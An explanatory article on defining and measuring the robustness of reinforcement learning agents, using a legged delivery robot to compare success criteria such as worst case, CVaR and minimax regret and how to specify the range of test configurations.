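# Robustness of reinforcement learning agents across real-world configurations

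## What robustness means for a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, learns by trial and error. After each action in its environment, the agent receives a number that rates the outcome, and over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The method suits problems where the goal is easy to state but the way to reach it is not. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of chess, where it is clear what winning means but much less clear which moves lead there.

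An agent trained this way learns behaviour that fits its training conditions. If the floor under a walking robot changes, or the screen layout in front of a software agent, behaviour that used to earn full reward may stop working. Robustness is, roughly, the absence of such failures. This definition leaves open which changes count and how much success is enough, and researchers have answered both questions in quite different ways.

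### A delivery robot as a Markov decision process

Take a legged robot that carries a box across a lobby. The floor may be dry, wet or icy, and the box may be light or heavy. The usual model for such a task is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the chance of each next situation depends only on the present situation and the action. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez write it as a tuple of six parts, (S, A, r, P, μ, γ):

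- S is the set of *states*. A state here holds the robot's position, speed and tilt, and how the box sits on its back.
- A is the set of *actions*. Let one action be one stride, long or short, in some direction. (Real walking controllers work on a finer grain. They send target positions to the joint motors roughly 50 to 200 times a second, according to Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026), in *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*.)
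- r is the *reward*: 100 points when the box reaches its destination, nothing otherwise.
- P is the *transition function*. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. On a dry floor a long stride almost always leads to a state one stride further on. On ice it often leads to a state in which the robot lies on its side.
- μ is the distribution of starting states, such as the spot by the door where the robot picks up the box.
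- γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come.

The robot's *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* from one trial is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The aim of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

Some invented numbers show how that aim can produce a fragile robot. On a dry floor where the robot never falls, with γ = 0.99, a policy of long strides that delivers the box in 50 steps earns about 61 points, and a policy of short, careful strides that needs 80 steps earns about 45. If the long-striding robot falls nine times in ten on ice, its expected return there drops to about 6, while the careful policy still earns 45. The learning worked correctly, because it found the best policy for the dry floor the robot trained on.

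A robot acts on *observations*, such as camera images and joint angles, because it has no direct access to its state. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a *partially observable* MDP, which adds a set of observations and a sensor model that maps states to them. For example, the policy of the two-legged robot in *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) receives joint angles, joint speeds and the direction of gravity. Body mass, the forces on the feet and the properties of the feet are available only in the simulator. This matters for robustness because a policy must either infer a slippery floor from how the last few strides went or walk in a way that suits any floor.

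### Six configurations, and what stays fixed

A *configuration* is one complete setting of everything that can vary between trials. Three floors and two loads give six configurations. Each has its own MDP, with the same states, actions and reward but different transition probabilities. A configuration can also change the observations, for example if the camera sits two centimetres lower. The *range* is the set of configurations for which somebody claims robustness, which here is all six.

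An *assumption* is something the designers take to be true in all six configurations: the floor is level, sensor readings arrive without delay, the battery is charged, and nobody kicks the robot. A nearly flat battery violates an assumption rather than adding a seventh configuration, so the robustness claim doesn't cover it. The robot's success in the six configurations is then weak evidence about what will happen.

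Designers choose which conditions count as part of the configuration. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that motor torque depends on battery voltage, that the voltage drops under load and varies with temperature and age, and that simulators rarely model any of this. Most simulated training therefore assumes a perfect battery, explicitly or not. The designers could instead treat "full" and "nearly flat" as part of the configuration, which would turn six configurations into twelve. Treating ten such two-way assumptions this way, including the battery, would give 6,144.

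Ideally, a robust agent completes its task in every configuration it may meet, including those in which its designers' assumptions fail. Nobody can list all those configurations in advance, but designers can widen the range the agent is expected to handle by varying, one after another, the conditions they had assumed were fixed. Each addition requires more training and testing.

### The simulator and the real floor

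Walking robots are the clearest example of reinforcement learning in use in 2026, and some have begun to deliver parcels to front doors. Frey and colleagues report that policies trained entirely in simulation are now widely used to control them. The other major example is language models, which developers train by reinforcement learning on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers. Many of these models then work as agents that click, type and write code. The MDP also applies to these agents, since a tap on a phone screen is an action and the next screen is a state.

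Robots learn in simulators because a fall there breaks nothing and thousands of copies can run at once. Aljalbout and colleagues separate two things that can go wrong afterwards. The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. It comes from friction that varies with speed, surfaces that deform, joints that wear, sensors that lag. The *performance gap* is the difference that this makes to a given policy:

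G(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

where J is the expected return. The reality gap never closes completely. The performance gap can still be small, if the policy tolerates the differences, or large, if the policy earned its simulated score by exploiting errors in the simulator. A small performance gap is not yet robustness, though: a robot that falls in the simulator and falls in the lobby has a gap of zero.

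An agent's real-world performance can be far below its simulator score or above it, so the simulator score alone sets neither a lower nor an upper limit. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), an agent that scored 1,061% above human level in simulation scored 99% below it on the physical system. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) compares success in 4,096 randomised simulated environments with success on hardware. Several methods did well in simulation but transferred poorly. However, success rates were often lower in simulation than on the real robot, especially for the policies that transferred, because the heavy randomisation made the simulated test harder.

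*Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) reports the real experiment closest to the delivery robot's icy lobby. It compares two walking policies, one trained with the friction coefficient fixed at 1.0 and the other with coefficients between 0.6 and 1.0. On carpet, the two were hard to tell apart. On a wet vinyl sheet, used in place of ice, the policy trained with varied friction walked more steadily, but the robot slipped under both policies when it walked backward. Varied training seems to help, but only to a limited extent. Dai and colleagues warn that a policy trained on a fixed range of conditions can fail catastrophically when the real dynamics differ a lot from those in training, or become so cautious that it does the task badly. They therefore adapt the policy after training, and tested this on an oiled floor and under a load of up to 80% of the robot's weight.

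### How the definitions differ

The term "robust reinforcement learning" seems to date from 2000, when Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method that accounts for disturbances and modelling errors. They treated modelling errors as a kind of disturbance. If a real pendulum is heavier than its model, its motion departs from the prediction just as if something had pushed it. So they trained a controller against a "disturber" that applies the most harmful push w it can find. The controller maximises r + c²w², where r is the reward, and the disturber minimises it. The c²w² term penalises the disturber for large pushes.

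This controller and an ordinary one both learned to swing up a simulated pendulum with a mass of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01, and the ordinary controller needed fewer swings. When the mass was 3 kg and the friction coefficient was 0.3, only the robust controller succeeded. As in the example of long and short strides, the policy that was best in the training configuration failed when the configuration changed. The definition covers pushes and wrong physics but not faulty sensors, since the controller has the full state throughout. It also does not list specific conditions. The constant c sets how hard the disturber pushes, and Morimoto and Doya tested only one changed pendulum.

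Transition probabilities estimated from past data contain errors, and a policy that is optimal for the estimates can do badly under the true values. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, starts from this problem and distinguishes uncertainty, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where they are not. A robot that slips on a wet tile with probability exactly 0.1 faces uncertainty. If the probability is known only to lie between 0.05 and 0.2, the robot faces ambiguity. Iyengar gives each state and action a set of possible transition probabilities (an *uncertainty set*) and values a policy by its lowest expected reward over the set. This method suits changes in floor or load well, because they affect the transition probabilities. It does not cover a fogged camera or a wrong reward, since Iyengar treats the reward as certain.

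Later surveys broadened the definition. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Moos, Hansel and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods by what they disturb: transition probabilities, external forces, the agent's actions or its observations. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) also includes uncertain rewards. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez then widened the definition further, to methods that can cope with, or reduce the sensitivity to, "all the relevant sources of uncertainty", including uncertainty in any information the agent receives.

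This is the most inclusive of the definitions and also the hardest to test. It depends heavily on the word "relevant", and someone still has to decide what that covers. "Cope with" and "reduce the sensitivity to" also mean very different things. A robot that used to fall on ice nine times in ten and now falls five times in ten is less sensitive to ice, but it still falls too often to deliver parcels. The definition also describes methods, while whoever approves a particular robot needs a statement about one trained policy.

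Liu, Da and colleagues (2026) come closer to that in *AndroidReality*. In their study of agents that operate phones, they treat real use as a family of perturbed MDPs around a clean one. The task and the reward stay the same, while the perturbations change the appearance of the screen (a larger font, a rotated display), the course of events (a pop-up or a permission request) or the execution of actions (a tap that arrives late or not at all). Robustness is the ability to maintain task performance across the family. This definition has an advantage over the older ones because anyone can inspect the family and ask what is missing from it.

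However, "maintain" is relative to an agent's initial performance, so a poor agent has little performance to lose. Liu and colleagues note this of a model whose success rate fell only 2.27 percentage points under interruptions, from 43.1% without them. The definition also deliberately keeps the reward fixed, so it does not cover errors in the reward.

None of these four definitions explicitly covers environments that contain other agents. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) says a robust agent must handle unfamiliar co-players as well as unfamiliar environments and inputs. The transition probabilities can include a person who wanders across the lobby, but it is less obvious how they could include a second robot that is learning and changes its route in response to the first.

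### One policy for every configuration

A strong definition avoids most of these difficulties: an agent is robust over a range of configurations if a single policy completes the task in every one of them. A weak agent that fails the task doesn't qualify just because its performance drops only slightly between configurations. Nor can success on a dry floor make up for failure on ice.

The words "one policy" in the definition matter just as much. A weaker condition would require only that for each configuration, some policy works. One policy with long strides for dry days and another with short strides for icy days would satisfy it, but someone would have to know which day it is to choose between them. Under the stronger definition, the policy may adapt as it runs, by inferring the friction from its own slips, but an engineer may not replace it with another. Dai and colleagues, for instance,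 collect data under one new condition and fine-tune the policy for that condition. This may be sensible for a robot that will work on oil all year, but it produces a specialist for each condition, and even a perfect set of specialists would not be a robust policy.

Three neighbouring ideas are easy to mistake for robustness.

Safety concerns the harm an agent does while completing its task, so a robust agent can still be unsafe. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that should move a box without breaking a vase in its path. A robot could deliver the box on every floor and with every load, but break the vase each time.

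Average generalisation means good average performance across new conditions. If the lobby is icy one day in a hundred, a robot that always falls on ice and never falls elsewhere still succeeds on 99% of days. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* looks for such hidden failures in maze-navigating agents of a kind whose average performance had reached human level.

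Whether an agent has the right objective depends on what its reward measures. Leike and colleagues call a problem a robustness problem if the reward matches what people want, and a specification problem if it does not. A reward given for each box delivered, even when the contents are crushed, is wrong in all six configurations, however reliably the robot earns it.

### The parts of a complete claim

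The claim that the delivery robot is robust is too incomplete for a test to refute. A complete claim specifies five things.

| Part | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Task | Carry the box from the door to the front desk within three minutes, without a fall or a drop |
| Range | Dry, wet or icy floor, with a load of 2 kg or 15 kg, in all six combinations |
| Assumptions | Level floor, sensor delay under 20 milliseconds, battery at least half full, nobody touches the robot |
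| Criterion | At least 99% of trials succeed in the worst of the six configurations |
| Confidence | 95%, from trials on the real robot |

The 99% allows for chance failures. No finite number of trials can establish that a robot never falls, so a testable claim has to give a success rate instead of saying that the robot "completes".

A robot trained with a method designed for changed dynamics is not necessarily robust to changed dynamics, so naming the training method does not replace stating the range of changes the robot can handle. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 17 robust learning algorithms through 273 perturbation configurations and found that the kind of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well.

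Confidence is a separate part because a range soon includes more configurations than anyone can test. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) treats testing every instance in a class as unfeasible, so it divides the class into subsets and estimates the probability of success in each. Even in a single configuration, a few trials prove little. If a robot succeeds in all five trials on ice, its true success rate could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. Failures are far more informative. If the robot's true success rate were 99%, the probability of five failures in five independent trials would be one in ten billion.

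## Choosing the criterion of success across configurations

The example claim for the delivery robot required 99% success in the worst of its six configurations. If it had required 99% on average, a different policy might have ranked first on the same test results. It is better to choose the criterion before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to find one under which a favourite policy ranks first.

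### Five criteria and three policies

Let s(π, c) be the success rate of policy π in configuration c. Five criteria are common:

- A *threshold* in every configuration: s(π, c) ≥ τ for every c. The verdict is yes or no.
- The *worst case*: min_c s(π, c).
- The *weighted average*: Σ_c w(c) s(π, c), where w(c) is the share of trials that take place in configuration c.
- The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average over the worst few percent: (1/α) Σ_c v(c) s(π, c). Here α is a fraction such as 0.05. To find v(c), start with the configuration that has the lowest success rate and add up weights until they reach α. v(c) is the part of w(c) that went into the sum.
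- The *largest regret*: max_c [s*(c) − s(π, c)], where s*(c) is the highest success rate any policy could reach in c. Lower is better.

The table below gives invented results for three policies. Policy A takes long strides, B takes short ones, and C walks so slowly that it often misses the three-minute limit. Ice counts as one configuration here, whatever the load. It is much harder to cross than the ice in the earlier example, and no policy can cross it more than one time in ten.

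| | Dry, light load | Dry, heavy load | Wet, light load | Wet, heavy load | Ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Policy A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Policy B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Policy C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Best attainable | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.10 |

For all three policies, the worst 5% of deliveries are those on ice (1%) and those with a heavy load on a wet floor (4%). B's average over these deliveries is (0.01 × 0.08 + 0.04 × 0.85) / 0.05 = 0.70. B's largest regret is on the wet floor with a light load, where it falls short of the best attainable result by 0.98 − 0.88 = 0.10.

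| Criterion | A | B | C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.60 | A |
| Worst case | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | C |
| Average over the worst 5% | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 | B |
| Largest regret | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.39 | B |
| At least 0.85 everywhere | no | no | no | none |

Each of the three policies is best by some criterion, so "the most robust policy" has no meaning here until someone names the criterion.

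### What the average hides

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) point out in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that many research papers evaluate an agent by its average return per trial. This is a good criterion if every failure is equally bad. Over 1,000 deliveries, A fails about 32 times, B about 112 and C about 405, so A would be the best policy.

But the failures may fall on particular people. A customer who orders heavy goods in a rainy town gets A's 0.70 most of the time, even though A's average is 0.97. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues therefore suggest that in many applications it may be important to look at the worst-case user or, for a robot that handles objects, the worst-case object.

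The average also requires weights, which are often guesses. In this table, only a large error in the weights would change the ranking, since B would overtake A only if heavy loads on wet floors made up more than about 37% of deliveries, instead of 4%.

I think the bigger problem is that rare failures cost almost nothing.

If A never succeeded on ice, its average would drop by only 0.0005. *An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search* (2019) notes that agents trained over a range of physical parameters can likewise have an average close to the maximum even when performance drops sharply in parts of that range.

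Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, formalize this as a theorem. Their example is a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that runs to the corner and ignores the cheese does almost as well on average as one that looks for it. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is elsewhere in a fraction q of the training mazes, ignoring it lowers the average return by at most q. Real training only gets within some ε of the best possible average, so if q is no larger than ε, a mouse that does this well may still be ignoring the cheese.

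### How one configuration empties the worst case

The worst case is the standard criterion for robust MDPs, the line of work that goes back to Iyengar. With return in place of success rate, and 𝒫 as the uncertainty set, the aim is

max_π min_{P∈𝒫} E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …].

The worst-case criterion doesn't require weighting the configurations, and a policy's worst-case score is a lower bound on its average score under any weighting. If the worst-case score is 0.85, the average is at least 0.85 however often each configuration occurs.

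In the table, C has the best worst case only because it succeeds on ice 10% of the time, compared with 5% or 8% for the others. But its success rate on dry floors, where 85% of deliveries take place, is 39 percentage points lower than A's. No policy can exceed 10% on ice, so no policy can have a worst case above 10%, however well it does on other floors. If success on ice were impossible, all policies would tie with a worst case of zero.

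*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives an even starker case with two configurations. One policy scores 0 in both, and the other scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. The worst-case criterion favours the first policy, which never achieves anything, because its lowest score is one point higher. Economists have run into the same difficulty. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) studies a person who must learn from data of unknown quality. It rejects the worst-case criterion because the worst possible data contain no information, so a person using that criterion would ignore the data.

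One remedy is to take ice out of the range and record "no ice" as an assumption. The worst cases then become 0.70 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.60 for C, so the criterion distinguishes between the policies again. This is only honest if the robot stays indoors when the lobby ices over, because otherwise the failures still happen and the claim omits them.

A threshold has the same weakness, because one impossible configuration makes every policy fail. But on a sensible range it suits approval decisions, because it defines what is good enough. It doesn't rank the policies that pass, so it works best with another criterion. Without ice, A and B both pass a threshold of 0.70, and A's better average is then a good reason to prefer it. If the threshold is 0.85, only B passes.

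### The average over the worst few percent

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra et al., 2016) uses CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of trials, as a softer version of the worst case. It equals the ordinary average when α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α shrinks. With α = 0.05, an impossible configuration that makes up 1% of trials therefore lowers the result but doesn't determine it alone.

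The ranking depends on α. In the table, C is best for α up to about 1.1%, B from there to about 11%, and A above that. A claim about "the worst few percent" is therefore too vague. The weights also matter more here than for the average, because they determine which configurations fall in the tail.

CVaR is easily confused with a percentile, which marks the edge of the tail but doesn't measure how low returns fall beyond it. Rajeswaran and colleagues also report the 10th percentile of returns as a stand-in for the worst case. Across the configurations in the table, A's 10th percentile is 0.98, while its CVaR, the average over the worst 10%, is about 0.78.

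In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) show how to measure CVaR when there are too many configurations to list. They sample 10,000 solvable configurations at random, run the agent ten times in each, and select the worst α%. Then they run the agent again in those configurations and report only the new results. The second run is necessary because some configurations end up at the bottom through bad luck. If an agent's true success rate were 90% in all 10,000, about 128 would still show six or fewer successes out of ten by chance, so the worst 1% would appear to have a success rate of 60% or less.

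In a simulated robot navigation task, the training methods had similar averages over all configurations but differed clearly in the tail. Reporting only the average would have hidden most of the difference.

### Regret and the best attainable result

Regret measures how far each result falls short of the best possible in that configuration. Ice no longer decides the outcome under this criterion, because B falls short by only 0.02 there (0.08 against a possible 0.10), while A falls short by 0.16 with a heavy load on a wet floor (0.70 against a possible 0.86).

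Dennis and colleagues, who trace this criterion to the statistician Savage, prove that the policy with the smallest maximum regret succeeds wherever success is possible, provided two conditions hold. The first is that every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, and the gap g between the lowest success score and the highest failure score is larger than the spread of scores within either group. The second is that some policy succeeds in every configuration where success is possible. That policy loses at most the spread within a group, so its regret is below g everywhere. A policy that fails in a solvable configuration has a regret of at least g there, so it cannot have the smallest maximum regret.

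Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that a similar guarantee holds even when training is imperfect. If a policy can see which configuration it is in, and its largest regret is within ε of the minimum, its return is within ε of the best possible for any mix of configurations in the range. The corner-seeking mouse cannot meet this condition when ε is small, because even one maze with the cheese elsewhere gives it a large regret.

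Calculating regret requires knowing the best attainable result. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) notes that this result differs between configurations, so true regret can't be known without an oracle. Dennis and colleagues train a second agent and use its score as the reference. More generally, the best result anyone has achieved can stand in for the best possible one, but it may be too low, which makes regret look too small. If nobody had trained B, the best known result with a heavy load on a wet floor would be A's 0.70, and A's largest regret would appear to be 0.05 instead of 0.16.

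The same problem affects ice. Regret there is low only because the table lists 0.10 as the highest achievable success rate, and test results alone cannot distinguish an impossible configuration from one that nobody has solved yet. If some undiscovered policy could cross the ice nine times in ten, the regrets on ice would be 0.85 for A, 0.82 for B and 0.80 for C, and C would be the best policy again.

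Estimates of regret that are easier to compute seem unreliable. Rutherford and colleagues found that common ones correlate with the agent's success rate instead of with regret. In a solvable configuration, true regret falls as success rises, so these estimates are biased towards configurations the agent already solves. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports the same bias and adds that measuring exact success rates takes far more runs.

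Regret is a good way to choose between policies, but whoever approves one also needs to know how often it fails, which regret does not show even when measured perfectly. Policy B has the lowest worst-case regret and still fails on ice 92% of the time.

### One policy for all configurations, or one for each

The row of best attainable results in the table belongs to no single policy. Leaving out ice, some policy reaches at least 0.86 in each configuration, but none of A, B and C does so in all four. In symbols, robustness requires the first of these statements, while a set of specialists satisfies only the second:

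- There is a π such that, for every c, s(π, c) ≥ τ.
- For every c, there is a π such that s(π, c) ≥ τ.

Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) study the single-policy condition in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*. They look for one strategy that succeeds with at least a given probability in every environment, even though the agent does not know which environment it is in.

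The gap between the two statements is widest when configurations look alike but need opposite actions. Suppose the front desk is on the left in one building and on the right in another, the two lobbies look identical from the door, and a wrong turn uses up the three minutes. Always turning left succeeds in the first building, and always turning right succeeds in the second. A policy that turns left with probability x succeeds with probability x in the first and 1 − x in the second. Its worst-case success probability is the smaller of these, which is never above 0.5. Choosing the direction by a coin toss achieves 0.5, while any policy without randomness has a worst case of 0.

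Whether memory helps depends on whether the robot can recover from a mistake. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, analyses a similar problem in which the agent repeatedly faces the same choice. A *fixed* policy, whose action depends only on the present state, can do no better than choosing at random each time. An *adaptive* policy, whose action also depends on what has happened so far, chooses at random once, sees whether the result was good, and chooses correctly from then on. With γ = 0.99, the best fixed policy earns about 24.9 and the adaptive one about 49.3, out of a possible 49.7.

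Memory also helps if the agent can gather evidence before it commits. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a deck with one card missing. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like, then must name the missing card. A player who waits until 51 different cards have appeared names it correctly with probability 1. If the deck instead has one duplicate card, the player can only name the card that appears most often. With enough draws, the chance of success gets as close to 1 as they like, but never reaches it. An agent that has to tell a wet floor from an icy one faces the same problem as the player with the duplicate card, because slips happen on both floors and only their frequency differs. A success threshold of exactly 100% may therefore be unattainable even when every lower threshold is attainable.

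In the two lobbies, memory doesn't help because the first wrong turn ends the trial. But if the robot's camera can read a sign that points to the desk, the lobbies no longer look alike, and even a fixed policy can succeed in both.

An adaptive policy still counts as one policy, but researchers who claim it is robust should state when the robot's memory is cleared. A robot that remembers previous trials might fail only its first delivery in a new building, while one whose memory is cleared before every trial could keep failing half of its deliveries there.

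Look-alike configurations also cause trouble for regret. Regret copes with impossible configurations, but indistinguishable ones can stop it from separating better policies from worse, just as ice does for the worst case. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) combines two indistinguishable T-shaped mazes, which pay 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one, with ordinary mazes that pay at most 0.9. Turning at random earns 0 on average in each T-maze, so its regret is 1 in both, and no policy can get the larger of the two below 1. Regret in an ordinary maze is at most 0.9, so an agent that turns at random in the T-mazes has a largest regret of 1 whether it solves all the ordinary mazes or none of them. The paper's remedy is to keep the behaviour that achieves this minimum, then minimise the largest regret over the remaining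 mazes, and repeat.

### Why return and task completion can disagree

Most formulas in the literature use return instead of success rate, and the two can rank policies differently. In the earlier example, a delivery earned about 61 points with long strides and about 45 with short ones, because the discount factor penalises delay. A long-striding robot that falls on one delivery in five still earns about 49 points on average, more than a short-striding robot that never falls. The short-striding robot has the higher return only when the long-striding robot's success rate drops below about 74%.

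Many reward functions give more for faster success. In the mazes that Dennis and colleagues use, an agent that reaches the goal at step M out of a maximum of T receives 1 − 0.9 × M/T, and one that fails receives 0. An agent that always succeeds but takes 80% of the time allowed averages 0.28, while one that succeeds in only 60% of trials but takes 10% of the time when it does averages about 0.55. Their guarantee for regret also doesn't cover this reward, because the reward for success ranges from about 0.1 to nearly 1, while the gap between the slowest success and a failure is only about 0.1.

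Another of their examples shows that no choice of weights can fix this. There are five configurations, and a score of 75 or more counts as a success. One policy scores 75 in all of them. Each of five other policies scores 100 in four configurations and 0 in the remaining one, and each fails in a different configuration. These five policies average 80 in every configuration, so under any weights at least one of them has an average return of 80 or more, and the policy that always succeeds never has the highest average return. If each success instead counts as 1 and each failure as 0, that policy averages 1 and has the highest average under any weights that include all five configurations.

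Where speed or energy use matters, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend reporting each component of the reward separately. Designers can also limit a cost instead of trading it against success. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe constraints of the form P(total cost > η) ≤ ε. For the delivery robot, this could mean that at most one delivery in a hundred may use more than a set amount of battery charge. Time is handled similarly in the claim about the robot. The three-minute limit is part of the task, so a delivery that takes one minute and one that takes two minutes and fifty seconds each count as one success.

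## Specifying the range of configurations

Leaving ice out of the range raised policy B's worst case from 0.08 to 0.85, although the policy was unchanged. Almost any policy looks robust when the range excludes difficult conditions, so whoever sets the range can influence the conclusion as much as whoever chooses the criterion.

Specifying a range takes four steps: listing everything that can vary, working out where each item enters the loop between agent and environment, setting limits, and deciding which combinations to include. The second step often reveals items missing from the list. People tend to list what they can see, such as floors and boxes, and tracing the loop prompts them to consider things like a camera image that arrives late or a motor that delivers less output than the policy specified.

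### Where each factor enters the loop

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, offer a good model for this step. Their benchmark adds modules called *disruptors* to more than sixty simulated tasks, most of them for robots. (The project's documentation, Robust Gymnasium's *Overview*, gives a figure of at least 170 tasks.) One step of the loop runs as follows:

1. The environment produces the true state s and reward r.
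2. The *observation disruptor* replaces them with altered versions, which are all the agent receives.
3. The policy chooses an action a from the altered state.
4. The *action disruptor* turns a into the action that the robot actually carries out.
5. The environment moves to the next state. The *environment disruptor* may have changed its transition probabilities and reward function from the ones the designers expected.

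The final score is still based on the true rewards, so a falsely reported reward does harm only while the agent learns from it. A finished policy usually doesn't take the reward as input, so these errors rarely belong in the range of configurations for a deployed robot.

Some disruptors add random noise, while others use an adversary to pick the most harmful change within set limits. Gu and colleagues use a language model as the adversary. It receives a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returns a false state. The environment disruptor can also change the robot's body, for example by increasing a torso length from 0.3 to 0.5, or disturb the workspace with wind or a second robot arm that gets in the way. Any of these changes can happen at every step, once per trial or at some other interval.

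A range for camera error needs to specify whether the error stays constant throughout a trial or changes from frame to frame. A policy can average out much of a two-degree jitter between frames, but averaging does not correct a camera that is two degrees off for the whole trial.

The benchmark has no separate disruptor for the starting state or for other agents. Testing a robot in a public lobby requires varying both, so each has its own row in the table below. The table expands the delivery robot's range to seven factors with five settings each.

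| Where it enters | Factor | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Camera height, compared with the design | −2, −1, 0, +1, +2 cm |
| Action | Share of the requested torque that the motors deliver | 80, 85, 90, 95, 100% |
| Transition | Friction coefficient of the floor | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Transition | Load | 2, 5, 8, 12, 15 kg |
| Reward | Destination | Front desk, lift, café, mail room, loading bay |
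| Starting state | Angle to the door | −40, −20, 0, 20, 40 degrees |
| Other agents | People crossing the lobby | 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 |

The destination counts as part of the reward because it determines which outcome earns the 100 points. A single policy can work for all five destinations only if someone tells the robot where to go.

Existing simulators are a poor guide to what the range should include. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked at 55 environments for testing agents under new conditions. The starting state varied in 42 of them, the observations in 29, the reward in 20 and the transition probabilities in only 19. They explain that rearranging objects or changing how a scene looks is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. A range based only on what the simulator offers could easily leave out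 friction and load, which matter a great deal to a walking robot.

### Limits, and the example of automated driving

Engineers who build automated vehicles already write down limits of this kind. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term *operational design domain* for the conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. ISO 34503, a 2023 standard for specifying such a domain, sorts the conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as traffic.

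An operational design domain lists conditions that someone at the roadside could see, while Robust-Gymnasium groups changes by the part of the agent-environment loop they affect. Fog is one condition in an operational design domain, but it affects several parts of the loop, since it blurs the camera image, makes other drivers slow down and often comes with a wet road. A designer who models fog only as a change in observations will test the agent on blurred images in traffic that behaves as it would in clear weather.

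Kirk and colleagues use driving to show how the two schemes correspond. The location affects the starting state, weather and light affect the observations, the road surface affects the transitions, and the journey affects the reward.

Operational design domains focus on conditions outside the vehicle. Engineers usually treat a worn motor as a fault and analyse it separately. This separation is risky for a learned policy because a weak motor and a heavy load both make the robot respond sluggishly, and the worst case may be when they occur together. The table therefore includes motor torque.

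It seems sensible to specify the range both as conditions people can see and as measured quantities. The people who decide each morning whether the robot goes out need limits they can check without an instrument, such as "no ice and no standing water." Testers need a number, such as "a friction coefficient of at least 0.3." Someone has to measure friction on wet and dry floors to connect the two.

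### Which combinations count

Seven factors with five settings each give 5⁷ = 78,125 configurations. At three minutes per delivery, one trial in each would take a real robot 163 days of nonstop walking, and a hundred trials in each would take about 45 years. A simulator running 4,096 copies at once could finish one trial per configuration in an hour, even at real-time speed. But an eighth factor with five settings would multiply all these times by five.

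Some combinations of parameter values can't occur. A heavy load lowers the battery voltage and therefore the torque, so a 15 kg load with full torque may be physically impossible. Removing such configurations is harmless, but removing those that are only unlikely is not, because the robot may still encounter them.

Designers can also exclude combinations by rule. For example, a rule might let the robot carry more than 8 kg only where the friction coefficient is at least 0.5. This excludes four of the 25 combinations of friction and load and leaves 65,625 configurations. As with the exclusion of ice, both the testers and the robot's users have to follow the rule.

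A smaller test can include every pair of settings. The seven factors give 525 pairs, of which 521 remain after applying the rule about heavy boxes. Each configuration contains 21 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen configurations can include them all. These configurations can still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a heavy load, a wet floor and a weak motor. The range in the claim should therefore remain all 65,625 configurations, even if the testers can run only a subset.

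### Training configurations and test configurations

Kirk and colleagues express a range mathematically as a *contextual MDP*. Their word for a configuration is "context", written c. It can affect the reward, the transition probabilities, the starting state and the observations, but not the set of available actions. At the start of a trial, chance selects c from a distribution p(c), and c then stays fixed until the trial ends:

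T((s′, c′) | (s, c), a) = 0 whenever c′ ≠ c.

Here T is the transition function, and the full state is the pair (s, c). If the policy can't observe c, the problem is partially observable.

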